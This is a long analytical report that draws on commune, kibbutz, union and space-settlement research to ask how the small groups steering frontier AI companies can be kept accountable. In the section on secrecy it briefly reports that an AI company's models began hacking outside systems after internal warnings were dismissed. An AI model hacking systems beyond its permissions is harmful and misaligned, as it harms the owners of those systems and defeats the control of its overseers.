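# What isolated founding communities can teach small groups that steer transformative AI

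## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) systems are the most capable AI systems at any given time. A handful of companies and research labs build them, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Inside each company, a few founders, directors and executives decide how to train a system, when to release it and who may use it. These systems may become transformative AI, meaning AI able to change economies and the balance of power as deeply as the industrial revolution did. If that happens while so few people make these decisions, they may hold more power than the leader of any commune, monastery or colony has held.

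*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which the leading AI projects run millions of superintelligent systems, and a tiny number of people control them with no effective oversight. Nobody knows how likely this is. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) sees a risk of roughly 23% that control of the future will fall to a group smaller than 25. The figure is largely a gut estimate, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend.

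Most of the people in charge seem to believe in what they are doing, and some have warned of the danger themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments and says their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has voiced a similar worry about a few powerful players controlling AI. Sincerity is limited comfort, because many commune founders were sincere too, and a group of believers can easily see an objection to the leader as an objection to the cause.

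Communes, monasteries, ships' crews, island settlements and polar stations were also small, cut off and devoted to a purpose. Only some of them kept their leaders answerable. The question is what made the difference, and how much of it applies to the people who steer AI.

### Who steers frontier AI

A White House meeting on 29 September 2026 gives a rough list of names. The executives there included Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page voluntary safety pact. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to the companies to press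 ahead and police themselves. The list leaves out the Chinese developers and people with less public jobs, such as research heads, board members and Anthropic's trustees. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors, while its seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Some observers would include many more people. A venture capitalist writing for Brookings argues that researchers and engineers hold the real power in AI labs, and that they have resisted military contracts and pressed executives into creating new oversight bodies.

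In this report, "steering group" means the few people whose decisions settle how a company trains, releases and uses a frontier AI system. Membership depends on a person's part in those decisions, whatever their title, so the group includes a research director who can hold back a release but not a board member who learns of it only once it is public.

### Communities, isolation and accountability

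A founding community is a small group that sets up its own rules for a shared mission, with its founders still present or only recently gone. Anthropic fits this fairly well because it is about five years old and all seven co-founders have a place in its voting structure. Google, which dates from 1998 and has a hired chief executive, fits less well. All of these companies are awkwardly large for the comparison. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026), far more people than lived in most communes. The closer match is between a community's leaders and a company's steering group, and the staff fall somewhere between community members and ordinary hired workers.

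Isolation means distance, secrecy or dependence that makes it hard for members to leave and for outsiders to look in. These two effects can occur separately. It is very hard to leave an Antarctic station in July, but the station can report to its headquarters by radio every day. Members of a secret society in a large city can go home any evening, yet their neighbours don't know what happens at the meetings. The historical communities were isolated mostly by distance, while AI companies are isolated more by secrecy and money.

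Accountable governance is an arrangement in which leaders must explain their decisions to people who can overrule or remove them. An executive who publishes long safety reports for readers with no say over the company is not accountable to them. A board that can dismiss the executive but learns only what the executive chooses to share lacks the knowledge to use its power. Under the September accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", the companies promise outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Evaluators can supply knowledge, but whether anyone gains the power to overrule a company's leaders depends on what each board is allowed to do and whether it is willing to do it.

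Communities have used a few standard devices to get both halves. A charter is the set of written rules that say who decides, who can object and how members remove a leader. Visitation is regular inspection by outsiders who have the right to question members and report faults. Members can also put pressure on a leader themselves by leaving or objecting, which social scientists call exit and voice.

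It also matters whom leaders answer to. Inward accountability means that leaders answer to the group's own members, and outward accountability means that they answer to people outside the group whom their decisions affect. Suppose forty settlers farm a valley. They elect a manager every spring, can dismiss the manager at any weekly meeting, and post the accounts on the barn wall. One year they vote unanimously to turn the river onto their own fields, and a town downstream loses its water. The manager answered to every settler but to nobody in the town, so the valley had inward accountability without outward accountability.

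When a small group steers transformative AI, its decisions affect nearly everyone outside it. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that a few private firms are in effect writing the rules of a new political order with no input from citizens. Giving employees more power would not answer that complaint and might make things worse. Anthropic, for example, set up a trust, run by trustees with no financial stake, to keep the company to its public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration statement, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust. This gives insiders a real check on power within the company, but it also lets them set aside the people whose job is to think about everybody else.

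### Three ways to lose control of leaders

Unchecked power is authority that nobody inside or outside the group can stop or reverse in practice. A right to stop or reverse that authority is not a check if its holders are too frightened or too ill-informed to use it.

Factional capture happens when a subgroup takes over the whole group's offices or information and uses them for its own ends. The faction need not be large or hold the top job. It may only need to control the accounts or who gets to see the leader.

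Founder dominance means that a founder keeps decisive control whatever the formal rules say. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss Altman, a co-founder, but the staff brought him back by threatening to leave en masse. The venture capitalist at Brookings cites this as proof of workers' power. The episode can be read that way, as inward accountability acting on the board, or equally as founder dominance, since a founder stayed in charge after the body entitled to remove him had tried to. Both readings could be true, and distinguishing them would require a case in which the staff and the founder wanted different things.

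One failure can lead to the next without anyone planning a takeover. Suppose the valley's manager is also its founder. The settlers admire the founder, nobody stands in the spring election, and after a few years they stop holding it. The founder grows old and leans on two aides, who keep the accounts and decide which complaints to pass on. Then the founder falls ill, and the aides go on issuing orders in the founder's name. Founder dominance has now become factional capture. If the aides also hold the only truck and the only radio, no settler can leave or call for help, and the aides' power has become unchecked.

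A faction may also drive out a founder first and then rewrite the charter so that nobody can remove the faction. A rule that makes founders easier to remove is therefore an incomplete safeguard. If the charter doesn't specify who takes over the founder's powers, the best-organised subgroup probably will.

One failure does not always lead to another. A dominant founder may still face a court, a creditor or a rival who can say no. Founders are sometimes right when everyone else is wrong, and young organisations often need someone who can decide fast. Founder dominance is a problem because it leaves no way to correct the founder's mistakes.

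### What a historical comparison can show

Comparing an isolated community, such as a monastery or a ship's crew, with an AI company can support a claim about AI when the same mechanism operates in both. A list of resemblances proves little. If a ship's captain has the only chart on board, the crew cannot tell whether the course is a bad one, so they cannot usefully object to it. Similarly, if only one executive at an AI company sees the full results of a safety test, the staff cannot judge decisions based on those results well enough to object usefully.

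The surrounding conditions must also be reasonably similar, because a difference in them may cancel the mechanism. AI companies have the advantage of operating within reach of regulators and newspapers. Their disadvantage is that a steering group with an AI workforce may need far fewer willing people than a captain, who needed a crew to work the ship. Findings that depend on the crew's power to stop work therefore apply poorly to AI companies, though findings about who sees the chart still apply well.

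The rules must also vary between groups. If every commune in a sample had a charismatic founder and no elections, we cannot learn from it what elections would have done. The useful cases are groups that faced much the same hardships under different rules. Even these comparisons can mislead, because groups usually choose their own rules. People who already trust one another may be more willing to adopt elections, and a historian could then credit the elections with results that came from the trust.

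The last check is for selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they failed or succeeded. Imagine 200 communities, of which 160 have a dominant founder and 40 do not. Twenty collapse. A historian who studies only those twenty finds a dominant founder in sixteen of them, or 80%, and concludes that dominant founders wreck communities. But sixteen of the 160 communities with a dominant founder collapsed, and so did four of the 40 without one, which is a rate of 10% in both groups. Founder dominance made no difference in this example, and the historian found it so often only because it was common in all the communities. This error is easy to make with communes because journalists and historians write up the famous disasters. It is just as easy to make the opposite error of studying only successes with monasteries, since the houses that lasted kept the archives.

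A comparison that passes all these checks still gives only the direction of an effect and some idea of the conditions it needs, not a rate. If a third of a set of communes broke up over their leaders, it doesn't follow that an AI company has a one-in-three chance of doing the same.

A long life does not prove that a community was well governed, though it is a convenient measure of success because historians can usually date a founding and an ending. A community may last because its land is rich, because its members have nowhere else to go, or because a leader whom nobody can remove keeps it going long after most of them would have left. A short life can result from a drought or from a sensible vote to disband. AI companies could face a decision like that vote. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic asks job candidates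 how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. A survival table would count a company that did this as a failure, even though it might be the best decision its leaders ever made.

### How isolated AI teams are

Secrecy is the closest thing AI companies have to the physical isolation of founding communities. Companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, as 80,000 Hours notes, so outsiders may not know what the newest system can do. Confidentiality agreements also bind people who have left. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing stock they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the story appeared.

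Fear of dismissal can have the same effect without any contract. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired the three in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust". The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time and that the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute, and their account of their colleagues' fear is second-hand. Still, if staff can't tell what is permitted, the careful ones will also avoid much that is.

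Shared belief binds people more gently. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote that its mission had been central to their lives. Anthropic's statement of values describes the mission as the reason all its staff are there, and the interview question about worthless stock partly tests whether candidates agree. Such a test should keep out people who care only about money, but it may also keep out people who doubt the mission, including some who would be the group's best critics.

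Stock looks like the strongest tie. At the price Anthropic set for its public share offering in November 2026, its employees held about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average, by Fore's figures. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company reported its 2026 earnings. On an average holding, that leaves about $24 million locked up. Employees can still resign, since they normally keep the shares they have already earned, but the lock gives them a reason not to say anything that would hurt the price. So stock probably restrains voice more than exit, and it restrains exit less as employees sell their shares. For someone who had signed over a farm to a commune, the restraint was greater on exit, because leaving meant poverty.

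AI companies, however, leak information. During Altman's keynote speech on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu recounts. No island settlement had reporters calling its members. Companies must also disclose more when they sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Courts can compel companies to release documents that the press can't obtain. After Musk, another of OpenAI's co-founders, sued the company in 2024, the litigation made years of private emails among its leaders public. But news reports and lawsuits mostly come after the decisions they reveal, and the Times reported the ignored warnings after the hacking had already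 happened.

The biggest difference between an AI company and a ship or polar hut is that the company's staff can leave for a rival employer. Anthropic competes with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI for researchers, and it offers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for some senior engineering jobs. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang left OpenAI to lead a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, then returned. The companies also disagree in public, which exposes staff to views their own employer may not share. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that rival leaders objected to beliefs, attributed to people inside Anthropic, about ceding control to AI. A researcher who distrusts one steering group can therefore join another, which puts some pressure on a company that treats its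 staff badly. This does much less for people outside the industry, who have to live with the systems whichever company the researcher works for.

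## Theories of why small isolated groups lose their checks

The imagined settlers stopped holding their spring election because they had run out of people to replace the founder. They had broken no rule, and nobody had threatened them. The German sociologist Robert Michels thought that almost every organisation ends up with nobody to replace its leader, however democratic its members are at the start.

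### Leaders whom members cannot replace

In *Oligarchy*, extracts from a book first published in 1911, Michels (1966) describes the socialist parties and trade unions of his day. They are a hard test for critics of democracy, because they believed in equality and began by strictly limiting their leaders' power. The head of an Italian farm workers' league needed four-fifths of the vote to win office, and he could not negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. Any member could inspect the account books, partly so that all of them could learn to run the league. Many English unions chose their delegates in rotation or by lot.

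These methods failed as the delegates' work grew harder. A delegate came to need some knowledge of law and finance and a talent for speaking, and the members, who had other jobs, couldn't keep up. The delegate also learned by doing the work, so the gap in knowledge and skill widened with each year in office. The members still had the right to dismiss him, but they had nobody ready to replace him.

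Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, lists the resources that keep such leaders in place. They know more than the members do, they control the party's newspapers and travel at its expense, and they are better at politics. Each advantage makes the leaders harder to remove in a different way. Members who lack information can't tell whether a decision was bad. If they do find out, they can't easily tell the others. If they raise it at a meeting, they face a leader who has run many meetings and knows how to word the question.

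A leader who seems irreplaceable can use resignation, or the threat of it, to overcome opposition. In 1864 a member of the General Association of German Workers proposed a change to its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to quit unless the association protected him from such friction, and it expelled the member. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with their own members over a general strike, and the voters returned all but three of them. An offer to resign mostly reminds members that they have no replacement, even though it looks like submission to their judgment. A chief executive whom staff and investors think irreplaceable has the same power, even without mentioning resignation.

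Michels' argument about expertise applies to small groups, but his argument about size doesn't. Ten thousand people can't debate a decision in one room, while forty settlers or a dozen executives can. But if only one of the forty settlers understands the generator, the others depend on that settler however they vote. Isolation makes this dependence worse because the group can't hire a second engineer from the next town.

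Michels also thought that leaders who live off an organisation come to protect it at the expense of its purpose. Tolbert and Hiatt, in *On Organizations and Oligarchies*, retell the story of the March of Dimes, an American charity that raised money for polio research. It could have closed after a vaccine was discovered in the 1950s, but by then it had full-time staff and long contracts, and it took up birth defects instead. Few people would call that a scandal, but an AI company that ought to stop for safety reasons would face the same pressure to continue, with far more money behind it.

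### A tendency with exceptions

Michels summed up his findings as an iron law: "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His mentor Max Weber objected almost at once. In a letter of December 1910, which Drochon discusses, Weber wrote that domination usually runs both ways. A shoemaker has power over his customers because only he knows how to make shoes, but they also have power over him because they pay. Party members likewise have power over their leaders because they pay dues and vote. Michels thought the German socialist leaders had betrayed their members by retreating from revolution, but many members wanted better living conditions more than revolution. Leaders who are hard to remove may still do roughly what the members want.

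Some organisations resisted the drift. The best-known is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union that Lipset, Trow and Coleman studied in the 1950s. Two parties competed inside it, and its top offices changed hands fairly often. Members could force a referendum and elected their leaders directly. Those leaders earned little more than working printers, so they lost little by leaving office. Printers also worked odd hours and spent their free time together, so they could discuss union politics outside the leaders' control. Tolbert and Hiatt point out that nobody can separate the effects of these features. But research on worker-owned cooperatives points to some of the same ones, such as small pay differences, and also to rotating jobs so that no one person holds the expertise.

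In *Why Michels' 'iron law of oligarchy' is not an iron law* (2018), the organisation scholar Thomas Diefenbach rejects the law outright and argues that democratic organisations can stay free of oligarchy. The printers' union is enough to show that the law has exceptions, but Lipset and his colleagues chose it because it was an exception, so their study can't show how strong the tendency towards oligarchy is. That takes a large sample of groups, which researchers have since found in wikis. Michels allowed for two partial remedies, better-educated members and competition between rival oligarchies, although he dropped the second from a later edition and ended up supporting Mussolini.

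Tolbert and Hiatt extend the argument to companies, where shareholders take the place of party members. Shareholders formally elect the directors, but they usually approve a list that the existing leadership drew up. The directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know. In several studies they review, companies in which one person was both chief executive and chair of the board had higher executive pay and more fraudulent financial reporting. These are correlations, and a powerful executive may get both jobs because the board was already weak. Either way, the board's right to dismiss an executive is a weaker check when that executive runs its meetings.

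### What happens when leaving is costly

The socialists Michels studied could quit their party. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how leaving a group ("exit") and objecting to how it is run ("voice") work together. Leaders learn from departures that something is wrong, and complaints can help them find out what it is. Leaders also take a complaint more seriously when the person making it might leave, so members who cannot leave lose some of their influence when they object.

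The political scientist Julian Waller applies this to colonies beyond Earth in *Characterizing Future Authoritarian Governance in the Space Domain*. Waller reasons that settlers on Mars would be unable to leave for decades at least. They could still object, but their neighbours may see an objection as a threat to the group because a mistake there can kill everyone. Most would then keep quiet. The same could happen in any group that believes it faces an emergency, including an AI company convinced that it must beat a less careful rival.

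Easier exit does not always make a group better run. Hirschman's starting example was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though shippers could use lorries. The customers who minded most switched first, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest, and public money covered the lost revenue. When a safety researcher leaves one AI company for another, the first company may likewise lose one of its strongest internal critics. Voice seems to work best when members can leave but would rather stay.

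Loyalty makes members reluctant to leave a group. Hirschman thought it mostly useful, since loyal members stay and try to put things right, but it can also keep them quiet. People who gave up a lot to join have a reason not to notice that the group is getting worse. Others notice but stay because they think they can do more good inside. Hirschman drew on accounts of American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in President Johnson's government. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, which soothed their consciences but made their objections predictable and therefore easy to discount. An outsider reading the minutes of those meetings would have found many objections, though they had little effect on the war.

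### How friends come to govern a group without rules

One response to Michels is to have as little organisation as possible. Parts of the American women's liberation movement tried this in the late 1960s, with groups that had no officers and no formal procedure. Freeman (1972), a member of the movement, argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that there is no such thing as a structureless group. People who meet for any length of time settle into some pattern of who speaks, who listens and who does what, and that pattern depends on friendships if they don't write rules for it.

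A few members can come to lead a group without planning to. They are friends who see one another between meetings, so they talk over the group's business and have partly agreed before the meeting starts. At the meeting, they pay more attention to one another than to anyone else. Newcomers don't know how decisions are made and can't look it up. They also can't vote the leaders out, because the leaders hold no office and may sincerely deny that they lead. Freeman thought a group was healthier when it had formal offices and at least two circles of friends competing for them, because the other members could then choose between the circles.

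Her remedy was a modest amount of structure. The group should give named people specific tasks, hold them to account for the results, rotate the jobs and share information with everyone. She conceded that some small, like-minded groups manage without any of this when they have a single task, their members talk constantly and nobody's skills are very specialised. A company's founding team may meet most of these conditions in its first year. It stops meeting them once one founder handles the money, another the research and a third government relations, and the founders may not notice the change.

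In *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the anarchist journal Black Rose, Cathy Levine called Freeman's essay destructive and defended small leaderless groups as a deliberate choice. She had a point, since formal rules don't abolish friendships. Michels found that German socialist leaders took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, even though the elections were open to every member. But rules can make it plain who holds power and give the others a way to take it back. Freeman drew on her own experience of one movement, so her essay describes a mechanism well but gives little evidence of how often it operates.

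Freeman warns against too little structure and Michels against what structure brings, but they agree that ordinary members lack information and a usable way to remove people. Extensive rules don't necessarily provide either.

### How coalitions shrink

Leaders also fight one another. Michels described how established leaders censor their rivals, call them incompetent and share power with those they can't keep down. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a mathematical model of when some members of a ruling group can safely expel the others. Each member has a number representing their power, which might come from troops, money or followers. In the simplest version, a subgroup can expel everyone else if it holds more than half of the group's total power. The three researchers later applied the approach to military governments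 in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009).

The members look ahead, so they won't join a purge if they expect their partners to purge them next. A group is therefore stable if no subgroup that could expel the rest would itself be stable. We can work out which groups are stable by starting with the smallest. A single ruler is always stable because there is nobody left to expel. A pair of unequal members is unstable because the stronger one holds more than half of their joint power and can expel the weaker. A pair of equals is stable because neither holds more than half.

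In a group whose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5, a subgroup needs more than 6, half the total, to purge the rest. No member has that much alone, but any two do together, with 7, 8 or 9. Because the two members of any pair have unequal power, the weaker one would be purged next. The weaker one therefore refuses to join the first purge, and all three stay, even if they loathe one another.

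When three members have powers of 1, 1 and 1, any two have enough power to expel the third. They can do so safely because the pair that remains is equal and therefore stable. The model doesn't determine which two will do it. Oddly, perfect equality among three people is less secure than powers of 3, 4 and 5, even though equality looks like the fairest arrangement.

If three members have powers of 3, 4 and 8, the strongest has more than half of the total of 15, so that member expels the other two and rules.

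The only difference between the first and third cases is that the strongest member's power has risen from 5 to 8. The balance would have ended as soon as that member passed 7, the combined power of the other two. Nobody had to cheat or rewrite the charter. The member may have inherited money or brought in loyal recruits, and the others may have welcomed the gain at the time. In a steering group, the gain could be control over most of the company's computing power. A charter that forbids coups but has no rule about such gains would not cover the moment when the danger arose.

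A group can also become unstable when a weaker member gains power. If the member with power 3 rises to 4, the powers become 4, 4 and 5, and the two equal members can expel the strongest and form a stable pair. Being much stronger than each of the others doesn't protect a member either. If a member with power 10 joins the original 3, 4 and 5, the newcomer has less than half of the total of 22. The other three have 12 between them and form a stable group, so they can expel the newcomer, and no stable group that includes the newcomer can stop them. Founders therefore have some reason to fear their lieutenants, who in turn have some reason to keep their own powers roughly equal.

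These results depend on strong assumptions. They assume that everyone knows how much power each member has, and that a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Nobody can make a binding promise, so members can't rely on an ally's promise not to turn on them later. Members can expel others without losing anything themselves, and those who are expelled lose all their power for good. Each member wants to stay in the ruling group and hold as large a share of its power as possible, and friendship and principle don't affect their choices. Altman's return to OpenAI shows how the assumption that expelled members lose their power can fail, since he still had the staff's support after the board dismissed him.

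The assumption about promises matters most for anyone designing safeguards. If a court can enforce a contract between members, or an outside body can reinstate someone the others expelled, the calculation changes at every step, and partners can trust each other without being equally strong. The model therefore fits isolated groups best, because no such outsider can reach them.

### The argument over space settlements

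The astrobiologist Charles Cockell argues that colonies on the Moon and Mars, where isolation would be nearly complete, will tend towards tyranny because their inhabitants depend on shared machines for air and water. Whoever runs the oxygen plant would have power over every settler. A dissident could not simply walk away, as one can on Earth, because the environment outside is, in a phrase of Cockell's that Waller quotes, "instantaneously lethal". Even well-meaning leaders could become tyrants. One careless person could kill everybody, so leaders would have an honest case for close surveillance and strict obedience, and settlers would find each new safety rule hard to oppose.

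Waller reaches a similar conclusion by looking at organisations. The first settlements will start as crews with a commander or company projects with a board, and neither is a democracy. Once a settlement has tens or hundreds of permanent residents, he expects one of three kinds of government. In a militarised settlement, everyone holds a rank in a single chain of command, which is weakest when the commander has to be replaced. In an exclusive oligarchy, which Waller finds the most plausible, a closed council of senior officers decides together and chooses its own successors. Under what he calls vocational corporatism, each occupation governs itself and sends representatives to a chamber that bargains with the leadership. The settlers could insist on this last arrangement because skilled people would be scarce and hard to replace. AI researchers have the same kind of bargaining power as long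 as their leaders need them.

Waller counts any government that isn't an electoral democracy as authoritarian, so his forecast is less bleak than it sounds. His definition might cover both a settlement whose engineers could block the council's decisions and one whose commander could shut off a family's air. His evidence consists of analogies, such as the Venetian republic and the East India companies. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (Ferguson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) cites him alongside Wójtowicz and Szocik, who think democracy or rule by technical experts is more likely on Mars than authoritarianism. Peter Leeson's work on pirates who elected and deposed their captains also shows that danger doesn't always lead to obedience.

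In *Interplanetary Federalism* (2015), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford proposes federation as the remedy. Settlements could run most of their own affairs while a federal government protected individual rights and kept the peace. Settlers could then appeal to that government against a local leader. But Waller expects that policing a colony from Earth would cost too much and might endanger the colony itself. Crawford's remedy is therefore easier to apply to an AI company, which courts can reach quickly, than to the space settlements he designed it for.

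Cockell doesn't think tyranny is inevitable. He has suggested building settlements with several independent sources of oxygen, so that no one person controls the supply. He has also looked for working examples on Earth, including the Isle of Eigg, a Scottish island with about a hundred residents. Private landlords owned the island for generations, and most islanders depended on them for their homes. In 1997 the residents bought it through a trust that they run with the regional council and a wildlife charity. Since 2008 they have also had their own electricity grid, which caps how much power each household can draw at once.

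The people of Eigg still depend on shared equipment, but no single person controls it, which suggests that ownership and rules matter at least as much as dependence. But Eigg is only one success, and it had the help of a ferry to the mainland, Scottish courts and two outside bodies in the trust. A settlement on Mars would lack most of that help.

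## Survival records of communes and monasteries

The island of Eigg is a single case, but religious sects and socialist reformers founded dozens of communes in nineteenth-century America. Most broke up within a few years, while a handful outlived their founders. Sociologists have compared the two groups to learn what makes a commune last.

### What the long-lived communes had in common

Rosabeth Moss Kanter made the best-known comparison in *Commitment and Community* (1972). She studied 30 American communes founded between 1780 and 1860 and counted as successful those that lasted at least 25 years, or about one generation. Nine did, among them the celibate Shakers and the Oneida community, whose members practised group marriage. The 21 failures included New Harmony, which broke up about two years after the British factory owner Robert Owen founded it in 1825.

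Kanter studied how communes get members to want to do what the commune needs, and grouped the practices she found into six "commitment mechanisms". Members gave up pleasures such as alcohol or sex (sacrifice) and handed over property they couldn't reclaim (investment). They loosened their ties to outsiders, and sometimes to their spouses and children (renunciation), while shared work and ritual tied them to the group (communion). They confessed their faults or listened to criticism from other members (mortification), and submitted to a higher purpose and the leaders who spoke for it (transcendence). The nine successful communes used more of these practices than the unsuccessful ones.

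Some of the practices may have been results of a commune's long life rather than causes of it. Kanter counted a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any time. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson objected to this, and *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) repeats his objection. A commune that lasts sixty years has far more chances to take up a practice, and to leave a record of it, than one that lasts two. The sociologist John Hall reanalysed Kanter's data and found that commitment was correlated with a shared ethnic background and belief in otherworldly powers. Many of the long-lived communes were sects that had emigrated together from German-speaking lands. Their members may have stayed partly because they would have been strangers anywhere else in America.

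### Why hard rules helped religious communes

Every commune has to deal with people who eat the meals and avoid the work. According to costly signalling theory, demanding rules help because freeloaders won't bother to keep them. Few people who only claim to believe in the cause will go without alcohol, tobacco and letters from home for years.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 religious and 53 secular. They searched historical records for what each commune forbade, such as certain foods, private possessions or contact with outsiders, and what it required, such as a style of dress or public confession. They then compared the number of these demands with the number of years the commune lasted.

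On average, the religious communes made more than twice as many demands as the secular ones, and the more a religious commune demanded, the longer it tended to last. Among secular communes, the number of demands made no difference to how long they lasted. In an earlier count of 200 communes, Sosis found that 39% of the religious ones were still going after twenty years, compared with 6% of the secular ones.

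The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge offer one explanation for the gap. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't disprove the promise. In a secular commune, people expect a better life now and can compare it with the life they left. If the comparison goes badly, a strict rule such as a ban on whisky becomes one more reason to leave. The mission of an AI company falls in between, because employees can't yet check what transformative AI will bring but may find out within a few years.

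The theory also implies that a test of devotion such as Anthropic's interview question about worthless stock is weak, because candidates lose nothing by giving the answer they think the company wants. Turning down a much better-paid job would be a more convincing signal.

### How the same rules protect a bad leader

Practices that keep freeloaders out of a commune can also help a bad leader stay in charge. Suppose the settlers in the valley had to sign over their farms when they joined. They are forbidden to write to relatives, and they confess their faults to the founder every Sunday. One settler discovers that the founder is selling the common grain for private profit. She keeps quiet because she can't afford to leave, has nobody outside to tell, and fears the founder will reveal what she has confessed. The community lasts another twenty years, which makes it a success by Kanter's measure.

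Some practices on Kanter's list protected leaders directly. Under transcendence, she included special privileges for leaders, leaders who groomed their own successors, and the absence of any procedure for recalling a leader. A commune with no recall procedure avoids recall campaigns, which can split a small group, so it may well last longer, but its survival does members little good if the leader is corrupt.

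The timing of a member's sacrifice matters as much as its size. People who serve a hard apprenticeship before joining can walk out having lost only time, while members who have signed away a farm feel the loss most when they want to leave. Both demands deter freeloaders, but only the lost farm gives the leader power over members who have changed their minds. Sosis and Bressler add early and late sacrifices into one total, so their results can't show whether a commune gains anything by making it hard to leave.

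### What a long life leaves out

Rubin and colleagues object that a community's age doesn't show whether its members achieved what they set out to do. The Foundation for Intentional Community's *The Value of Community* (2017) describes three women in Pittsburgh who set up a shared house, agreed to stay together for five to ten years, and parted as friends after eleven. By Kanter's threshold, their house was a failure. New Harmony also counts as a failure, yet Owen's son spent years afterwards working for social reforms partly influenced by his time there.

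Rubin and colleagues therefore surveyed existing communities about how satisfied they were. They contacted more than 1,400 communities, most of them in North America, and got usable answers from 215, nearly always from one person answering for the whole community. Thirteen questions were about how the community made decisions, such as whether the process was fair, whether it was easy to understand and whether it excluded some voices. The researchers combined the answers into a satisfaction score out of ten.

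Communities that said they had no leader and made decisions as equals scored about 0.9 points higher on satisfaction than the rest, after the researchers controlled for age, membership and rules of entry. Members were no more satisfied in older communities, or in those that demanded more of new members, such as vows, contracts or the surrender of property. This suggests that the practices associated with survival in the nineteenth century do little to increase members' satisfaction today.

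The result for equality is weaker than it looks. The survey measured satisfaction with decision-making, and people who describe their community as equal will probably also describe its decisions as fair. Freeman's warning about leaderless groups also applies, since the person who answered the survey for a community without formal leaders may well have been an informal leader. Communities that decided by consensus were no more satisfied than those that voted or followed a leader, which would be surprising if equality caused the satisfaction. All the factors together explained only 11% of the variation in satisfaction.

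The survey also covers only inward accountability. Nobody asked the neighbours.

### Term limits on the kibbutz

The kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements, tried to stop a permanent leadership from forming by replacing their managers every two or three years, a practice they called *rotatzia* (rotation). In principle, this solves Michels' problem of the leader whom nobody can replace, because many members learn to do the job. A survey of workers in 33 kibbutz farm branches and 27 factories found more potential managers than the kibbutzim needed at any one time, which is some evidence that rotation did train enough members.

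The anthropologist Reuven Shapira asked in *Communal decline* (2001) whether rotation cured oligarchy, and concluded over several decades of research that it made oligarchy worse. The kibbutzim belonged to federations that ran shared businesses and political movements. Managers of a single kibbutz rotated, but the heads of the federations did not. Yitzhak Tabenkin and Meir Yaari, who led two of the largest movements, kept their influence for decades. Tabenkin formally retired in 1961 but still defeated his successors on major policy questions in 1967.

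Rotation strengthened the heads of the kibbutz federations. A manager who had run a kibbutz factory for three years had to find another post or go back to ordinary work, and the federation heads decided who got the attractive posts in their organizations. An ambitious manager therefore had good reason to please them, even at the expense of the kibbutz members who had elected him. Managers who stayed loyal to their members often lost office just as they were becoming effective. Short terms also left managers inexperienced, so veterans could steer them from behind the scenes.

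Shapira knew this world from the inside, after fifty years as a kibbutz member and two decades in management jobs. But he relied on his own reading of careers and motives, and did not compare his cases with similar kibbutzim that had no rotation. He also argued that entrenched leaders hide their self-interest by pretending to serve the public. That may be true, but it makes his argument hard to disprove, because a leader who hides self-interest well looks much like an honest one.

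His own remedy lets good leaders stay longer but makes each extra term harder to win. A leader could serve two four-year terms in the usual way, would need two-thirds of the vote for a third and 88% for a fourth, and could never have a fifth. The threshold rises because a leader in office gathers prestige and clients, whose votes are weak evidence of how far members trust the leader. No federation seems to have tried the full scheme. Israel's Labor Party used a similar rule before the 1977 election. Members of parliament seeking a third or later term needed 60% support in the party's council, and many veterans lost their places.

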